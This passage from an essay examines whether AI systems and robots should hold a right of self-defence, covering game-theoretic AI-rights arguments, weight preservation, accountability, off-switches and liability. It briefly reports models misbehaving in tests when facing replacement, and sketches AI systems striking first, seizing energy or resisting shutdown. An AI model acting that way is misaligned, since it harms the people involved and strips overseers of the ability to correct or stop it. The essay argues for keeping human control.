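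*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that society confers, along with a set of rights and responsibilities. On that view, respecting an AI system means giving due weight to its status, capabilities, role, and those rights and responsibilities. A legislature could therefore give a machine a right not to be assaulted and leave the police to enforce it.

### Trade instead of conflict

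Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for legal rights for AI systems on grounds that have nothing to do with moral status. Someone who wanted to turn their case into one for a defensive right would have to add the last two lines:

1. Humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals each have reason to strike first.
2. Legal rights can give both sides more to gain from peace.
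3. A right of self-defence is one of the rights that would do this.
4. So AI systems should have a right of self-defence.

They start with a simple game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

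Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would not be a reliable remedy. Humans would have to give AI systems more than the 1,000 they could get by rebelling, and keep more than the 3,000 humans could get by leaving the systems alone. If a lone attack by humans brings in 5,000, they could meet both conditions by, for instance, giving up 1,500 and keeping 3,500. If it brings in only 3,999, no division works, because the two minimums add up to 4,000. Every concession also leaves humans with less, so AI systems would have good reason to doubt that humans would keep the promise.

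Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could gain from a lone attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (civil claims for damages). They warn that rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make humans less safe.

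Salib and Goldstein's package of rights does not include a right to use force, and their model counts against adding one, because defensive force injures someone, whereas trade makes both sides richer. Even with contract rights, the game has an outcome in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that rational actors prefer to attack when striking first gives an advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. To a nervous human, a machine preparing to defend itself would look much like one preparing to attack. The right to sue is a much safer substitute, because it gives an AI system a way to respond to an injury without force.

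The second premise also has limits, because trade keeps the peace only while humans have something to offer. If AI systems were most short of energy, which humans also need to survive, the systems would gain more by seizing it than by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein accept this but still favour granting rights too early rather than too late, partly because they expect humans to unite and override the rights if the systems become dangerous. That reason would not apply to a defensive right, because a machine might use the right against the people trying to revoke it.

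### What a broken machine loses

The simplest argument against a defensive right is about proportionality:

1. Force that injures a person is proportionate only if it averts a comparable harm.
2. People can repair a damaged machine or restore it from a copy.
3. So a machine under attack stands to lose nothing comparable to a life or a limb.
4. So it may not injure anyone to save itself.

Lintvedt and Sandvik apply this reasoning to police robots. They argue that a robot may be damaged beyond repair, "but it is not alive", so its force may be excessive if it reacts as a human officer would.

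The second premise is true only if somebody has kept a copy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the *weights* (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences about future models, but does not commit to acting on those preferences. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

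This makes retirement reversible in principle, but it does not preserve everything a machine could lose. Suppose the shop robot has worked for six months and stores its memories on board. If a vandal destroys it, its memories of those months are lost, even though the weights survive on the manufacturer's server. *Model deprecations* says that Anthropic hopes to make past models available, but Anthropic does not promise that anyone will run them again. If a machine had projects of its own, permanent storage would do little to advance them.

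In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and saves its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They point out that a digital system already pauses between clock ticks, so switching it off is only a longer pause.

The missing memories are easy to protect with frequent backups. If the shop robot copies its memory to a server at three every morning and a vandal smashes it at four in the afternoon, it loses thirteen hours of memories. With hourly copies, it would lose less than one. Saving thirteen hours of memories from minding a phone counter hardly seems to justify injuring a customer's wrist. A robot should not gain a right to use rougher force because its memory is rarely backed up, just as it should not gain one because its motors are slow.

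Pain is a more serious problem for the argument, because no backup can undo it. A woman who wakes up with no memory of a beating still suffered it. If a machine could suffer, an attack on it might do grave harm even if every part were replaceable, and the third premise would be false. But engineers could let such a machine switch off its damage signals, or itself, as soon as somebody attacked it. Human victims can't do this, which is one reason they need force.

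Anthropic also keeps weights for safety reasons, because some of its models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A credible promise to store a model's weights may weaken its motive to misbehave, and has far smaller downsides than giving the model a right to act on that motive.

### Answering for mistakes

People who use force in self-defence know that they may have to justify it in court. Critics of machine rights argue that this check would be missing:

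1. The law can trust private people with force because it can punish those who misuse it.
2. Nobody can punish a machine.
3. So the law should not trust machines with force of their own.

The German criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle questions the second premise in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), the opening chapter of a book edited by Sabine Gless and Helena Whalen-Bridge. She doubts that punishment would deter robots, since deterrence works on people who know the rule and feel tempted to break it. But punishment is also a way to tell victims that somebody wronged them and they were not merely unlucky. A robot that could explain its choices and change its later conduct in response to blame might be able to take part in that exchange, unlike a small child or an animal.

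*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that fixed rules will never be enough for a robot that has to deal with people, because human behaviour is too hard to predict. Robots that could cope with this unpredictability would have some of the capacities for choice that make blame appropriate. Lawmakers could also give robots money of their own to pay compensation, an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017 under the name "electronic persons".

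These replies show that some future machine might in some sense answer for its acts, but they offer less to the man with the broken wrist. Hörnle herself wonders whether the public would find a trial without real penalties pointless. Thousands of identical robots may also share the software that produces a robot's conduct, so correcting the one on trial achieves little unless the manufacturer corrects the rest.

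A related argument concerns evidence:

1. Self-defence depends on what the defender perceived and why he acted on it.
2. Courts cannot check a machine's account of this.
3. So machines should not have a defence that depends on it.

A machine's sensors record events more reliably than frightened people remember them. But a recording of a man raising his arm does not show why the software classed that as an attack. Jurors can compare a human defendant's story with what they would have felt themselves, but they have no such comparison for a machine's report that it was afraid. The manufacturer usually holds the records, and it may be facing a claim itself. These problems are a fairly strong objection to a right that depends on the machine's own perceptions. They are a weaker objection to a rule that depends only on what the cameras recorded, and such a rule would suit delegated defence just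 as well.

### Who may switch it off

The argument that worries AI safety researchers most is about control:

1. People must be able to correct or stop a machine that is going wrong.
2. A defensive right would let a machine resist whenever it judged that somebody was wrongly interfering with it.
3. Machines that are going wrong are the likeliest to misjudge this.
4. So a defensive right would weaken human control when people most need it.

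Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, extends the worry to AI rights in general. In an interview quoted in Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, he warned that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down".

Alexander and Simon reply that a machine could have rights and still have an off-switch. They doubt that current language models qualify as persons and do not advocate building systems that would. But if such a system existed and had a right to continue existing, American law could still require an off-switch, because courts routinely balance rights against one another. The state may quarantine people with infectious diseases, commit people to hospital against their will and hold suspects before trial. Suspending a machine while saving its weights and state is much more like those measures than like an execution.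 Regular safety reviews would then determine whether the suspension should continue.

This is a good answer to Bengio, but it does not support a right for machines to *resist*. A person in quarantine can challenge the order before a judge but may not use force against the staff. Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code even forbids people to forcibly resist an unlawful arrest if they know a police officer is making it, because they can contest it afterwards. A suspended machine could also contest its suspension afterwards, through a human representative, having lost only time.

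In version D of the shop example, the owner may therefore press the switch even if the robot turns out to be a person. But if it is a person, she could no longer have it crushed afterwards, and she might need a reviewer's permission to keep it switched off.

### Who is liable for a robot's force

The remaining argument against a defensive right is that other people would hide behind it:

1. If a robot's force is justified in its own right, the robot has wronged nobody.
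2. The manufacturer and the owner could then say that there is no wrong for them to answer for.
3. But they chose the robot's strength, its settings and where it stands.
4. So the right would shield the people who ought to answer.

The second premise need not hold, because a legislature could grant the right and still hold manufacturers liable for every injury. But the law would then treat the same blow as justified for the robot and wrongful for the company that programmed it, and defendants would exploit the contradiction. The argument is easier to assess under current law.

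The easiest criminal case is an owner who uses a robot to hurt somebody. Hörnle treats the robot as a tool, like a gun, however intelligent it is. If nobody intended the injury, prosecutors have to show that somebody was reckless or negligent, which means proving what caused the injury and what a careful programmer would have done differently. Proving this is especially hard if the robot has kept learning since it left the factory. Hörnle thinks it might be reasonable to treat merely exposing people to such robots as negligent when they first appear, but in the long run she prefers strict licensing and civil compensation.

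Many legal systems are more lenient toward a driver who swerves into somebody to save his own life. Hörnle notes that the reason for this leniency does not cover a programmer who decides, while in no danger himself, that a car should always put its passengers first. Panic would likewise not excuse the programmer of a guard robot.

Sometimes nobody is clearly to blame, as when the programmer followed good practice, the shop followed the manual, and the robot still broke an innocent man's wrist. Lawyers call this the *responsibility gap*. According to Hörnle's summary, Thomas Weigend's chapter in the same volume takes the reasoning that makes companies criminally liable for what their employees do and extends it to robots. Weigend would hold a company liable only if people acting for it were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. This helps when fault is spread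 too thinly across a company for any one employee to deserve a conviction, but it leaves the gap open when everyone was careful.

Blaming whoever was nearest does not solve the problem. Another chapter of the book, by Janneke de Snaijer, finds that Swiss law holds surgeons unreasonably responsible for their surgical robots while also requiring them to use new technology. A shop assistant expected to supervise a guard robot in two and a half seconds could end up in the same position.

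Civil law can do more, because a victim can get compensation without anyone going to prison. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes the popular proposal to apply *strict liability* to all AI harms, which would make defendants pay even if they were not careless. Courts already apply that standard to people who use dynamite or keep tame lions, but an AI-enabled treadmill is less dangerous. Henderson expects ordinary negligence and product liability to handle most cases, with special legislation for potentially catastrophic activities and insurance for many of the losses that tort law does not cover.

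That argument is persuasive for AI in general but less so for a robot whose job includes using force on people. Such a robot is closer to the lion, because its maker knows that it will sometimes hurt the wrong person. A victim who had to prove carelessness could lose because the robot was as good as any on the market. Strict liability limited to robots that use force, with compulsory insurance, would cover that victim.

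The insurance need not be expensive if false alarms are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the shop robot would wrongly flag about ten people in eleven months. Under the earlier illustrative figures, shoving one of them would cost an average of $300 for broken wrists and $100 for the very small risk of death. If the robot shoved all ten, the total would be about $4,000, which a shop that can afford a $13,500 robot could probably insure against. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the total would be about $400,000, and no sensible insurer would cover the robot at a price the shop could pay.

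Compensation would then no longer depend on finding somebody to blame. Part of the gap in criminal law would remain, but that is better than convicting people who took every reasonable care. Weigend's approach can close the rest by attributing a robot's harmful act to the company behind it. A defensive right would reopen that part of the gap, because the company could argue that its robot had acted within its own rights and there was no wrongdoing to attribute.
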